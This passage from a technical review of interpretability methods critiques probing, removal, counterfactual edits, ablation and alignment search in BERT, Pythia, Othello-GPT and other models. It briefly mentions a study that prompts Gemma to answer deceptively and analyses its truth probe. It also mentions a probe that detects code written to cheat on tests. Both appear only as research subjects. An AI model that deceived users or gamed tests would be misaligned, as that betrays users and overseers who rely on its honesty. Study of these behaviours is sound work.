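where the distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. If the probe is still 90% sure that the subject is singular, the distance from equal probabilities is 0.4 and completeness is 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2.

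For a property that the intervention should leave alone, they compare the probe's probabilities before and after:

selectivity = 1 − (distance between before and after) / (largest possible distance).

If the probe was 80% sure that the other noun was plural and is now 60% sure, the distance is 0.2. The largest possible distance is 0.8, so selectivity is 0.75. Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, each averaged over the test sentences, so it is low whenever either score is low. An intervention that does nothing is perfectly selective, but its completeness and reliability are zero if the probe was certain of the subject's number beforehand.

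None of the tested methods was reliable in all of BERT's layers, and every method showed a trade-off between completeness and selectivity. The two removal methods, INLP and RLACE, were less complete and less reliable at every layer than interventions that change the property's value, for example from singular to plural. RLACE searches for the smallest set of directions whose removal erases the property. More reliable interventions also had larger effects on BERT's choice of verb. A small effect after a removal may therefore mean that the removal worked poorly rather than that BERT ignores the property.

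Part of removal's disadvantage may come from how Canby and colleagues define completeness. Suppose that after an edit, the probe assigns a 90% probability to "plural" for a singular subject. The edit scores 0.9 as a change from singular to plural, but only 0.2 as a removal, because it has overshot 50%. A removal has to bring the probe to exactly 50% on every sentence, while a change of value only has to push it far enough in one direction. The validation probes were also trained only on sentences with singular or plural subjects, so their confidence about a vector that is neither may not mean much.

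These are reasons to be careful with the comparison, but INLP may still leave usable information behind while damaging other properties. Canby and colleagues did not test mean projection or LEACE, so their results don't show whether these gentler removals have the same problem.

### Removal in random encoders

None of these studies reports running the same removal on a random encoder. Elazar and colleagues and Dobrzeniecka and colleagues compare the chosen directions with random ones within pretrained BERT, which tests whether the chosen directions matter more than others but not whether training made them matter. An untrained BERT would predict almost no words correctly, so a researcher would have to measure how far the removal shifts its probabilities instead of how much it lowers accuracy.

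*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to such a comparison, although it doesn't remove anything. They studied Pythia at 19 checkpoints, starting after a single training step, when the weights are still almost random. At each checkpoint they trained a linear probe and measured how sensitive the model's prediction error is to tiny changes along the probe's directions.

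Their measure starts from the gradient, the vector of these sensitivities for every coordinate of the representation. They calculate the share of the gradient's squared length that lies along the probe's directions, and divide it by the share expected for the same number of random directions. The final score compares the logarithm of this ratio with the one for a probe trained on arbitrary labels, and is positive when the model's error is more sensitive along the directions for the real property.

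In the one-billion-parameter Pythia model, the score for part of speech was positive in 24% of measurements during the first 32 training steps and in all measurements from step 64 onwards. This is consistent with training making the output sensitive to part of speech. In the 410-million-parameter model, however, 80% of the early measurements were already positive, so the results for a nearly untrained network differ between the two models.

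Wang and colleagues warn against citing their measure as evidence that a model uses a concept. A gradient describes the effect of a very small change, whereas removing a property is a large change. The probe's directions can also contain other features correlated with part of speech, a problem Kumar and colleagues also found with INLP.

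## Changing a property's value: counterfactual interventions

In the two-head example, removing z from the independent data flipped half of head A's predictions. A researcher can instead reverse z's sign, so that the model represents a plural subject as singular. Head A's logit then changes from 2z + 0.5s to −2z + 0.5s, and its verb changes in every sentence. Head B still computes 2s, so its verb never changes.

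Reversing a property's value is a stricter test than removing it because the output should change in a predictable direction. If an edit only scrambles the vector, a model choosing between "is" and "are" should be right about half the time. If the edit reverses the subject's number and the model relies on that information, the model should pick the wrong verb almost every time, which general damage rarely causes. Damage could still push every sentence towards "are", and a researcher who only changed singular subjects to plural would mistake this for success, so it is important to test both directions.

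### Pushing a vector across the boundary

INLP deletes the part of a representation h that lies along a probe's weight vector w. A counterfactual edit can reverse that part instead:

h′ = h − 2 [(w · h) / (w · w)] w.

In the earlier example, with w = (3, 4) and h = (2, 1), this subtracts 0.8 times w, twice as much as INLP did. The result is h′ = (−0.4, −2.2), and the product with w changes from 10 to −10. If the probe has no constant term, its decision boundary is where this product is zero, so h′ is the mirror image of h across the boundary. The probe then predicts the opposite value with the same confidence.

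Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, extend this to several probes at once. INLP supplies weight vectors w₁, w₂ and so on, all at right angles to each other, which we can scale to length 1. If h_N is what remains of h after INLP has removed all of these directions, the two edited vectors are

h⁺ = h_N + α Σ |wᵢ · h| wᵢ

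h⁻ = h_N − α Σ |wᵢ · h| wᵢ.

Every probe now classifies h⁺ as having the property and h⁻ as lacking it, regardless of how it classified h. The number α sets the strength of the edit. With α = 1, each component keeps its original size, and only its sign can change. Ravfogel and colleagues used eight directions and α = 4, so their edit also made each component four times as large.

### Clause boundaries and verb agreement

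They applied this to sentences like "The skater the officers love ___ happy", where BERT has to fill the gap with "is" or "are". The gap lies outside the relative clause "the officers love", so the verb should agree with "skater". If BERT represented the gap as inside the clause, it should make the verb agree with "officers" instead. Editing the vector at the gap to h⁺, which encodes "inside", should therefore increase errors, and editing it to h⁻, which encodes "outside", should reduce them.

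This design edits the position of the clause boundary and measures whether the verb is singular or plural, two properties connected only by grammar. Ravfogel and colleagues put all the verbs in the probes' training sentences in the past tense so that the directions wouldn't contain information about number agreement. They also matched the vocabulary so that a probe couldn't identify relative clauses by the words alone. For example, "liked the book" is in a relative clause in "My cousin that liked the book hated movies" but not in "My cousin liked the book and hated movies".

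Each edit changed one layer in one of six sizes of BERT, and the remaining layers ran as usual. The effect was measured as the probability of the wrong verb divided by the combined probability of "is" and "are". The clause boundary was decodable at every layer, but only edits to the middle layers changed the verb in the way grammar predicts. In BERT's base version, directions learned from one type of relative clause also affected agreement in sentences with other types, so those directions can't encode only one sentence pattern.

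As one control, they edited sentences where the clause boundary doesn't affect the correct verb, for example because both nouns are singular. As another, they built counterfactuals from ten random subspaces. Eight random directions carry on average only about 1% of the squared length of a 768-number vector, so this second control may be too easy to beat, like the ones for mean projection and LEACE. The opposite predictions for h⁺ and h⁻ are a better safeguard, since damage to the vector is unlikely to make BERT's agreement more accurate.

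### A task that requires the property

Elazar and colleagues measured how well BERT predicted words in general, and we don't know in advance whether that task requires a given property. In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) use a task that a model can solve only with the property, and require that the model solve it well. The model must then be using the property, and the remaining question is which of its representations it gets the property from. If removing the property has no effect at any representation, the removal method is at fault.

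They tested BERT on number agreement in sentences from Wikipedia. In "The boy that holds the keys ___ to the movies", BERT should give "goes" a higher probability than "go". They used INLP to remove grammatical number from either the subject noun or the masked verb, rather than change its value. The table shows how many percentage points of agreement accuracy BERT lost at selected layers after this removal, and how many it lost after the same number of random directions were deleted.

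| Layer | Number removed from the noun | Random directions, noun | Number removed from the masked verb | Random directions, masked verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (word embeddings) | 32 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 29 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 22 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 29 | 0 |
| 11 | 0 | 0 | 33 | 1 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 23 | 1 |

A linear probe could decode the noun's grammatical number almost perfectly at every layer, but removing this information after layer 8 did not hurt performance. By then, BERT has already passed it to the masked verb and no longer needs the copy at the noun. Lasri and colleagues traced its route by blocking attention. Performance fell by about 10 points when the masked verb could not attend directly to the noun, and by up to about 40 when no word could. Much of the information therefore reaches the verb through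 other words.

The vectors at layer 0 are BERT's trained word embeddings. A random encoder that keeps these embeddings has the same vectors, so a probe at that layer must score the same on both networks. Yet removing grammatical number there lowers pretrained BERT's score by 32 points. BERT therefore relies on information that a probe can decode equally well from a network with random layers. This result doesn't extend to fully random encoders.

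Lasri and colleagues also ran a stricter control than removing random directions. They removed the directions that encode verb number from the noun's representation, and the directions that encode noun number from the masked verb's representation. Neither removal noticeably harmed agreement. This makes it less likely that INLP damages agreement whenever it removes directions that matter for some kind of word. Reversing the encoded number would have been a stronger test, because BERT should then have preferred "go" after "The boy" instead of just becoming less accurate.

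### Othello: a random baseline and an intervention

Few studies combine a random-network baseline for the probe with an edit to the representation. Li, Hopkins and colleagues did both in *Emergent World Representations* (2023). They trained a language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it the board. Probes could decode the state of each square from the model's representations, and did worse on a randomly initialized network. When the researchers edited the representation so that the probe decoded a different disc on a square, the model's predictions shifted towards the moves that would be legal on the edited board.

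The probing gap supports the claim that training made the board more decodable. The edit adds evidence that the model relies on its board representation. This evidence is fairly specific, because changing one disc makes particular moves legal and others illegal, and general damage would be unlikely to produce the right set of moves.

If the random network had scored as well as the trained one, we would have no evidence that training made the board easier to decode. Equal scores are possible with a powerful enough probe, because the list of moves determines the board. The edit would still have been evidence that the trained model uses the board to choose moves. We would also want to repeat the search and edit on the random network, as a control for the method.

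### When decodability is flat and the effect is not

Two papers from 2026 report properties that are easy to decode across many layers but whose effect on the output depends heavily on where or how a researcher intervenes. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* defines a vision-language axis in Chameleon-7B as the average embedding of text tokens minus the average embedding of image tokens. The researchers remove each vector's component along this axis while the model answers text-only questions, which ask either whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point or what the value of a logical expression is.

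A probe given only a vector's position on the axis identified the type of question in the model's input with an average accuracy of 94% in layers 0 to 6 and 98% in layers 7 to 15. Removing the component along this axis at layer 5 lowered the model's accuracy on the navigation questions by 27.6 points and raised it on the logic questions by 5.6. The navigation loss was about 21 points at layers 6 and 7 and at most six at layers 0 to 4.

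None of 101 random directions matched the effect of the axis. A stricter control used 20 random directions, with each edit scaled to change the vectors as much as removing the axis did. Removing the axis from the first eight layers hurt navigation by 15.2 points more than logic, while the random edits averaged −1.9 points on the same measure, so the size of the edit doesn't explain the damage.

What the axis represents is less clear. The two kinds of question use different words, so the probe may only be detecting vocabulary. In Qwen3-VL-8B, another model in the study, the axis identified the kind of question only 54.0% of the time, compared with an average of 82.5% for random directions, yet removing the axis did more damage than removing any of 100 random directions. Chameleon also answered only 42% of the navigation questions correctly before any edit, although they are yes-or-no questions.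 The fall to about 14% suggests that it often stopped giving usable answers. In another run, the same edit at layer 5 lowered accuracy by only 13.2 points.

Changing the value gave a weaker result than removing it. Increasing the component by 30% in Chameleon's first eight layers lowered navigation accuracy by 15.3 points, though it might be expected to help if a larger component meant more spatial information. The paper suggests that the model may already use the signal at full capacity, or that this axis separates text from images too broadly. After removing the component at layer 5, the researchers pushed the next layer's vectors along the axis, which restored eight points of accuracy. Pushing them along random directions restored 6.8 points on average, so this recovery doesn't show that the axis is special. The model seems to need the component at roughly its usual strength, but we can't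 conclude that the component encodes a property whose value the model uses.

In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) gave language models causal questions about invented worlds, such as one where smoking prevents lung cancer. On 80 such questions, a linear probe on Qwen2.5-7B identified with 99.4% accuracy the answer that the text supports, at both layer 8 and layer 16. The model's own yes-or-no answers were right only half the time.

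To see whether the model uses this information, they compared pairs of questions that differ only in which thing is supposed to cause the other. They took the direction along which the vectors in a pair differ most and edited it after the model's last layer. In one test, they projected the direction out and measured how much the model's next-word probabilities still differed within 30 pairs. In the other, they set the coordinate along it to a typical value from questions that agree with common sense and measured accuracy on the 80 invented-world questions. The nonsense direction in the table comes from applying the same procedure to questions with made-up words.

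| Direction | Change in the difference within pairs after projecting out | Accuracy after setting the coordinate (50.0% before) |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | −96.3% | 51.2% |
| Nonsense | −31.7% | 51.2% |
| Random | +0.7% | 50.0% |

Projecting out the direction had a huge effect, while changing its value had none that they could detect. The two tests measure different outputs, which may explain this. After the last layer, the model only rescales the vector and multiplies it by a matrix. Apart from the rescaling, moving the vector a distance d along a direction v of length 1 changes the preference for "Yes" over "No" by

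d × v · (w_yes − w_no),

where w_yes and w_no are the matrix rows for the two words. If v is nearly at right angles to w_yes − w_no, this is close to zero for any moderate d, though the edit can still change the probabilities of other words. The projection test counts those changes, but the accuracy test doesn't.

The change in value was also small, about half a standard deviation, since the coordinate averaged 26.25 on the commonsense questions and 24.09 on the others. Even raising it to two standard deviations above the commonsense average left accuracy at 48.7%. But neither edit gave a question the value of its reversed partner, which is the change that should reverse the answer according to theory. Ding and Zhang consider the result inconclusive because 80 questions are too few to detect a change of less than about ten percentage points.

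They also copied the entire vector after the last layer from a commonsense question that the model had answered correctly into 42 questions that it had answered incorrectly. This made 57.1% of the answers right, compared with 31.0% for vectors from random questions. They conclude that the copied vector carries enough information to correct more than half the answers. But nothing after the last layer uses any other part of the text, so the model must repeat its answer to the question the vector came from, and the 57.1% is just how often that answer was also right for the new question.

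### Edits the model would not produce itself

A model may respond strangely to vectors it never produces, so an edit's effect on the output may not reflect how the model normally works. Removing a property can create the same problem. Projecting out Ding and Zhang's direction sets its coordinate to zero, nearly seven standard deviations below the commonsense average. They argue that the random direction rules out this problem because projecting it out is the same type of edit, but that edit may have moved the vectors much less. *LEACE*, which leaves the average vector unchanged, reduced the difference within pairs by only 21.6%. Setting the coordinate to its average instead of zero would separate the effect of losing information from the effect of the shift.

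Ravfogel and colleagues' edits may also leave the normal range, because α = 4 makes components four times as large. They report similar trends for other values of α, so the result is less likely to depend on an extreme setting. Even an edit within the normal range can mislead if it changes a correlated cue.

In the earlier data, z, the number of the subject, and s, the number of the nearest noun, match 90% of the time. The average vector is (1, 0.8) for plural subjects and (−1, −0.8) for singular ones, so a natural way to make a plural subject singular is to subtract the difference, (2, 1.6). When both nouns are plural, this turns (1, 1) into (−1, −0.6), and head B's logit goes from 2 to −1.2. Its verb becomes singular, as predicted for a model that relies on the subject, although B ignores the subject. Predicting the direction of the change doesn't distinguish B from such a model here, because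 both cues change the verb in the same direction. If the researcher estimates the averages from sentences in which z and s are independent, the difference is (2, 0), and subtracting it leaves B's logit unchanged.

An edit can also activate a part of the model that is normally inactive. Suppose the representation contains z and another number v that is zero for every real sentence, and the head computes s + 2v. Reversing the vector (z, v) along the direction (1, 1) turns (1, 0) into (0, −1) for a plural subject, so the logit becomes s − 2 and the verb is singular whatever s is. For a singular subject, (−1, 0) becomes (0, 1), and the verb is always plural. The edited model follows the new value of z perfectly, although the unedited model does not use z.

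Copying the position along (1, 1) from a real sentence with the opposite value gives the same result. The edit produces the vector (0, −1), while a real singular subject has (−1, 0), so the complete vector is abnormal even though its position along (1, 1) is normal. A researcher could catch the problem by comparing complete vectors, or by editing z alone and finding that the verb stays the same.

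Training a probe with a penalty on large weights would not produce the direction (1, 1), because v is always zero in the training data and putting weight on it would not improve the probe's accuracy. A search for the direction that best produces the predicted output could well find (1, 1), and this risk is greater when researchers train a flexible alignment map to find the variable they want to edit.

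## Ablating units and features

A researcher who ablates part of a network, such as a unit, a feature or an attention head (a component that moves information between words), must choose what replaces its normal activity.

### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Zero ablation sets the activity of a unit or feature to 0. Mean ablation sets it to its average over many inputs. Resample ablation replaces it with the activity of the same unit or feature on another input.

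The choice between zero and mean ablation matters because later layers may depend on a unit's usual level even when that level carries no information. Suppose a unit's activity u is 10 for every sentence, and the head computes the logit 2z + u − 10, which equals 2z, where z is again +1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones. Zero ablation changes the logit to 2z − 10, which is always negative, so the model gets every plural subject wrong. Mean ablation leaves u at 10 and changes nothing, which is the better result here because a constant carries no information about the subject.

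Mean ablation can set a unit to a value the later layers never receive in normal use. For example, a unit that is always 0 or 1 may average 0.5. Resampling gives the unit a normal value taken from another input, but that value also brings in information from that input. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats the three methods as different doses of the same component, so a result at one dose need not hold at another.

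### Retraining the probe or re-running the model

After ablating a set of units S from a representation h, a researcher can train a new probe g′ on the remaining representation h₋S, or run the model's own head c on it. The new probe's accuracy measures how decodable the property is from the remaining units. Comparing c(h₋S) with c(h) measures how much the output depends on the units in S.

*The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition* (Luo, Mok and Love, 2024) shows how easily people can mistake one test for the other. Neuroscientists have found cells in and around the hippocampus that fire when an animal is in a particular place (place cells), faces a particular way (head-direction cells) or is near a wall (border cells), and many think these "spatial cells" underlie navigation. Luo, Mok and Love looked for similar units in networks that recognize objects and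 have never had to navigate.

One study built a virtual laboratory with a square area for an agent to move in. It divided the area into 289 positions and took 24 pictures at each, 15 degrees apart. It passed the pictures through two convolutional networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, testing each network with weights trained on object recognition and with random weights. Linear regressions predicted the agent's position, heading and distance to the nearest wall from the networks' activity.

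Luo and colleagues measured errors in position as a fraction of the area's width. If this is the straight-line distance, always guessing the centre would give an average error of about 0.4. They plot the errors but don't list the values. When the regression was trained on 30% of the positions, all six networks did far better than the baselines on unseen positions. The untrained VGG-16 was somewhat less accurate than the trained one.

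Luo and colleagues then classified the units by criteria from neuroscience. For example, a unit counted as border-like if it was sufficiently more active near one of the walls than in the centre. Many units met the criteria for place, head-direction or border cells, and most units in VGG-16 responded to more than one of these variables. The untrained networks also contained such units.

Luo and colleagues tested whether the units that met the criteria for spatial cells mattered for decoding. They ranked units by how strongly each one met a given criterion, excluded a growing percentage from the top of the ranking, and trained new regressions on the rest. Accuracy hardly fell even when they excluded a large proportion, and excluding the same number of random units had a similar effect. Excluding the units with the largest regression weights reduced accuracy more, but the remaining units still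 allowed some decoding at high exclusion levels. They concluded that spatial cells have no privileged role in spatial cognition.

### Redundancy is not lack of use

A small example shows why this doesn't follow. Let x and y be the agent's coordinates, and suppose a network has four units:

u₁ = x, u₂ = y, u₃ = x + y, u₄ = x − y.

A regression retrained without u₁ and u₂ can still recover both coordinates perfectly, because x = (u₃ + u₄)/2 and y = (u₃ − u₄)/2. If the network steers by reading x from u₁, setting u₁ to zero leaves it unable to tell left from right, but a network that steers by (u₃ + u₄)/2 would be unaffected. The retrained regression gets a perfect score in both cases.

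Luo and colleagues' exclusions therefore show redundancy, meaning that the rest of the network carries much the same information, as we would expect when thousands of units respond to the same picture. But Luo and colleagues never ran the networks' own output layers without the excluded units, so they did not test whether object recognition depends on those units. In a shorter conference version, they call the exclusions lesions. In an animal lesion study, researchers damage part of the brain and then observe what the animal does. The equivalent here would be to ablate the units and score the network on its task.

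eLife, a journal that publishes reviews alongside papers, called the findings important but the direct evidence for them "incomplete". One of its three reviewers made nearly the same objection to *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*. To justify the claim about spatial cognition, this reviewer wrote, the network would have to perform a task such as navigation, and the researchers would have to see how well it did after lesions to the tuned units. The reviewer added that being able to decode position from many weakly tuned units is not surprising.

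This proposal would work only if the researchers did not retrain the navigation head after the lesion. A retrained head could switch to other units, as the regressions did, and the experiment would measure redundancy again.

Other objections concerned the comparison with brains. The walls of the virtual room had distinctive features, which may have made position unusually easy to read from a picture. Real place and head-direction cells also keep working in the dark, when a vision network would have no visual information to use. The paper also does not discuss experiments that manipulated these cells in animals, which are part of the evidence that the cells matter.

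Luo and colleagues replied that they meant their networks as a null hypothesis, not a model of the brain, and that anyone claiming a special role for a type of cell should have to rule it out. One reviewer had objected that fitting regressions to spatial labels amounts to turning a recognition network into a navigation network. Luo and colleagues answered that such regressions are standard in neuroscience and that untrained networks also support decoding.

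The null hypothesis is a good defence of the first half of the study. If random networks contain place-like units, finding some in a trained network is weak evidence that training produced them for navigation. But the null hypothesis doesn't support the claim that the units are superfluous. The reply lists possible new experiments, including blurring the pictures and changing the environment, but none in which a network does a task with the units ablated. eLife lists the paper as not revised.

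### Ablating features of a truth probe

Tiwari and colleagues, who split a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into features, did run the model after each ablation. They gave it factual statements with an instruction to answer deceptively. Their sparse autoencoder approximates the vector at layer 20 as a sum of features, each with an activity fᵢ and a direction dᵢ. To ablate a set of features S, they subtracted its contribution,

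h′ = h − Σ fᵢdᵢ (summed over the features in S),

and ran the remaining layers on h′.

Some features ranked high for both the probe and the model's answer ("shared"), and others ranked high only for the probe ("probe-only"). Ablating 16 shared features flipped 13% of the answers, and ablating 54 flipped 27%. Ablating probe-only features flipped about 6%, and ablating random features flipped 1%. The 27% is near the top of the range. Across five different samples of the data, ablating about 23 features flipped an average of 10.5% of the answers for shared features and 5.9% for probe-only ones.

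An ablation could also change the answer by breaking the model, but coherence, the share of outputs that are still either "True" or "False", stayed at 100% in these comparisons. The size of the edit doesn't explain the difference either. Sixteen shared features made up 5.7% of the vector's length and flipped more answers than the 16 features most aligned with the probe, which made up 13.9%.

The coherence check can't detect a bias toward one answer, since a model that answers "False" to everything is perfectly coherent. In one test, the model initially answered "True" to 710 of 800 statements. Ablating the shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and four from "False" to "True". Tiwari and colleagues regard this consistency as a mark of causal features, but most of the imbalance comes from the model's original answers. If every answer had been equally likely to flip, we would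 expect about 80 flips to "False" and 10 to "True".

Their ablation also sets each feature's activity to zero. Suppose a shared feature were equally active on true and false statements and always pushed the model towards "True". Removing it would flip some answers to "False", as zeroing the constant u did in the first example, although the feature carries no information about whether a statement is true. Mean ablation would show whether the answers depend on how the features vary between statements.

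Tiwari and colleagues also compared several ways of choosing 16 features. The table gives averages over five samples.

| How they chose the features | Answers flipped | Relative shift in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the probe's reading | 17.6% | 0.399 |
| High in both rankings (shared) | 12.1% | 0.049 |
| Alignment with the probe | 6.1% | 0.164 |
| Sensitivity of the model's answer | 5.4% | 0.055 |
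| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

The features that flipped the most answers were chosen using the probe alone, without any information about the model's output. A feature contributes fᵢ(w · dᵢ) to the probe's reading, where w is the probe's weight vector. Ranking by alignment uses only w · dᵢ, so it can put a feature that is almost never active at the top. Including activity made the probe a much better guide. Deleting the probe's whole direction flipped 18.1% of answers, so that direction does affect the output. The paper's title, *Decodability is Not Causality*, is true in general, but the failure in this experiment came from judging features by alignment alone.

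### When ablation has no effect

If ablating a feature changes the output, and suitable controls do not, the output depends on that feature in some way. If the output does not change, the model may not use the feature, but several other explanations are possible.

The effects of ablating several features together may cancel. Tiwari and colleagues removed the shared features cumulatively, starting with the most important. The share of flipped answers rose to 31% with 96 features removed, then fell to 10% with all 126 removed, because the lowest-ranked features pushed the answer the other way. If one feature adds 3 to a logit and another subtracts 3, removing both leaves the logit unchanged, even though the output depends on each.

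The ablated features may also contain too little of the property. In a side experiment on Qwen3-8B, Tiwari and colleagues tried to use an autoencoder's features to split up a probe that detects code written to cheat on tests. The features preserved only 26% of the probe's margin between code that cheats and code that doesn't. Ablating 50 of them flipped 32.7% of the probe's predictions on the autoencoder's reconstruction, but only 2.1% on the original vectors. The experiment did not measure what the model wrote after the ablation, but a test of the model could fail for the same reason.

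Finally, the network may have a second copy of the information. Suppose a property X is either 0 or 1, units A and B both copy it, and the output is 1 if A or B is 1:

A = X, B = X, output = A or B.

When X is 1, setting either A or B to 0 leaves the other at 1, so the output is still 1. When X is 0, both units are already 0, so ablating them does nothing. A researcher who ablated one unit at a time would therefore find no effect, although the output always equals X. Setting both units to 0 makes the output 0 for every input, which shows that the output depends on them.

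A single edit can also reveal it if the edit turns a unit on rather than off. When X is 0, replacing A's value with a 1 from another input changes the output to 1, even though B is still 0. This is resample ablation with a deliberately chosen donor input. It works because either unit alone can turn the output on, whereas turning one off has no effect while the other is on. If the output were "A and B", turning one unit off would change the output, but turning one on would not.

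### Later layers that compensate

In the example above, B does the same thing whether or not A is there. In real networks, later components can also change what they do when an earlier one is removed, which researchers call self-repair. *Copy Suppression* (2023) examines self-repair in GPT-2 Small, an early language model, on sentences such as "After Anna and Tom sat down, Anna passed the salt to". Three attention heads, called Name Mover Heads, copy the right name, "Tom", to the output. When the researchers ablated all three, later heads made up for part of the loss.

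Ablating the Name Movers can understate their contribution, partly because later heads then stop opposing the answer. Suppose the Name Movers add 3 to the score for "Tom", and a later head subtracts 1 because it suppresses whatever word the model is about to predict. The score is 2. Without the Name Movers, the later head has nothing to suppress, so it contributes 0 and the score falls to 0. The drop is 2, although the Name Movers contributed 3.

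*Copy Suppression* measures how much each later head c contributes before the ablation (x_c) and after it (y_c), and calculates its share of the repair:

share = (y_c − x_c) / Σ (yᵢ − xᵢ),

where the sum covers all the later components. Two suppressing heads accounted for 39%. Other heads had no large opposing effect in normal use but began to support the right name after the ablation.

Self-repair also occurs outside sentences about names. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) resample-ablated single attention heads in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of its training data. For each head, the paper took the 2% of tokens where the head had the largest direct effect on the output, and compared the loss of that effect with the total change in the model's score. The model partly repaired the loss of many heads in the later layers, by an amount that varied from token to token. Ablating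 one of these heads will therefore often show some effect, but a smaller one than the head's normal contribution.

Compensation may be more widespread than these studies suggest. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* points out that the usual way of measuring it becomes less accurate further from the output, and gives this as the reason researchers have found compensating components only in late layers.

### Which joint ablations would settle a case

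Intervening on A and B together can distinguish a backup from a unit that does nothing, which removing A alone can't do. The table compares four small networks in which A always copies X. In the compensating network, B turns on only when X is 1 and A is off. In the other three, B copies X. Each entry shows whether the intervention changes the output when X is 1. In the last column, we remove A and hold B at the value it had before the removal.

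| Network | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both | Remove A, hold B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies: output is A or B | No | No | Yes | No |
| Compensation: output is A or B | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Idle copy: output is B | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Output ignores A and B | No | No | No | No |

Removing both units shows that the output depends on at least one of them, but doesn't show that it depends on A. To test that, we compare removing both with removing B alone. In the network with an idle copy, removing A as well makes no further difference. Removing A while holding B at the value it had before the ablation shows whether B already carried the same information or changed in response.

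If we exclude A and retrain the probe, it can still read X perfectly from B in three of these networks: the one with two copies, the one where A is idle, and the one whose output ignores both units. In the compensating network the new probe fails because B is always 0 while A is working, yet the model can do without A. A probe's accuracy after we exclude a unit is therefore a poor guide to how the model would behave if we ablated that unit.

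Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since 20 components have more than a million subsets. A researcher could instead ablate every component that a probe can read the property from, then restore them one at a time. If restoring A alone brings the output back, A is enough to support it, even though ablating A alone had no effect. This would happen for both A and B if the model can use either copy, but only for B if A is idle.

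Later layers can make a removed property decodable again, as Elazar and colleagues found in BERT, so the ablation has to continue through those layers. A control should also ablate equally large, randomly chosen parts of the network. If the output still doesn't change, the evidence that the network doesn't use the property is much stronger than after a single ablation, though effects that cancel out or a copy that the probe missed could still explain the result.

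## Running the causal tests on random networks

Probes can score well on random networks, and researchers turned to causal tests partly to avoid this problem. But some causal tests begin by searching for the part of the representation to edit, and a flexible enough search might succeed on a random network too.

### Swapping part of a representation

An interchange intervention runs a model on two inputs, the base and the source, and replaces part of the base's representation with the same part of the source's. Resample ablation makes the same kind of swap, but for an interchange intervention, researchers start from a hypothesized algorithm that predicts the output after every swap. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the model gives the predicted output.

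Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, explain the method with a tiny network that decides whether two statements are both true. The inputs x₁ and x₂ are 1 for true and 0 for false, and there are two hidden units:

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The network answers "true" when h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8, which happens only when both inputs are 1.

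Suppose h₁ stores the first statement and h₂ the second. Take a base in which only the second statement is true, so the units are (−0.34, 0.94), and a source in which both are true, so the units are (0.60, 1.28). Copying h₁ from the source should make the first statement true as well and change the output to "true". The swap gives (0.60, 0.94), which sums to 1.54, so the network still outputs "false". This is the only failure among the 16 pairs of base and source, so the IIA for this swap is 15/16, or 94%.

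The network encodes the two statements in separate directions, not separate units. Rotating (h₁, h₂) by 20 degrees recovers (x₁, x₂). If we rotate both vectors, swap the first coordinate and rotate back, the network gives the predicted answer for all 16 pairs.

In a large network, nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds one by training. It uses an orthogonal matrix R, which rotates or reflects vectors without stretching them, and computes

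h′ = R⁻¹(first k coordinates of R·h_source, remaining coordinates of R·h_base).

Gradient descent adjusts R, with the network's weights fixed, so that the head's output on h′ matches the algorithm's prediction as often as possible. R is an alignment map because it determines which part of the representation counts as the variable. Unlike training a probe, training R uses the head's output, so IIA reflects what the head responds to. However, R is also trained to increase a quantity close to IIA.

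### Linear maps on random networks

Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on networks that compare two pairs of objects. The correct answer is "true" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. For example, (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are true, and (A, B, C, C) is false. A trained network with 16 units per layer solved the task perfectly. DAS reached an IIA of 100% in the first layer for the algorithm that checks each pair separately and then compares the results. Without a rotation, the best match between variables and individual units reached 73%, compared with 50% for guessing.

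Geiger and colleagues then ran DAS on random networks, which were right only half the time. IIA stayed near 50% in small networks but rose as the hidden layer became much wider than the 16-number input. It reached 64% when the hidden layer was 256 times as wide as the input, according to Sheng's later account of the experiment. Geiger and colleagues conclude that DAS "cannot construct entirely new behaviors from random structure".

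The increase with width is a reason to be less confident. A rotation in 16 dimensions has 120 adjustable angles, while one in 4,096 dimensions has about 8.4 million, even if many of them make no difference to the swap. For the trained networks, each rotation was learned from 640,000 examples and its IIA was reported on those same examples. If the same was done for the random networks, some of the increase may come from memorization.

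Another way to test the search is to give it a target that no network should have learned. *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024), a benchmark of intervention methods, does this by adapting Hewitt and Liang's control tasks. A method has to steer the model towards arbitrary outputs instead of grammatical ones, and success counts against it. This control is useful even on a pretrained model because it measures how much of the effect the search could have produced for any target.

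### DAS on a random BERT

For their best-known result, Geiger and colleagues further trained BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ in a single word. For example, "A man is talking to someone in a car" follows from the same sentence with "taxi" in place of "car", because every taxi is a car. Negation reverses the relation, so "The people are not playing instruments" does not follow from "The people are not playing sitars".

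The hypothesized algorithm has one variable for whether the sentences contain a negation and another for whether the first word entails the second. DAS reached an IIA of 100% at layer 9, using 256 of the 768 dimensions for each variable. But a second search split a representation of the entailment variable into two parts that represented the individual words, with IIAs of 97% to 98%. BERT may therefore have been storing the two words at layer 9 and comparing them later. Even on a trained network, a perfect IIA for a variable doesn't show that the network has already computed it.

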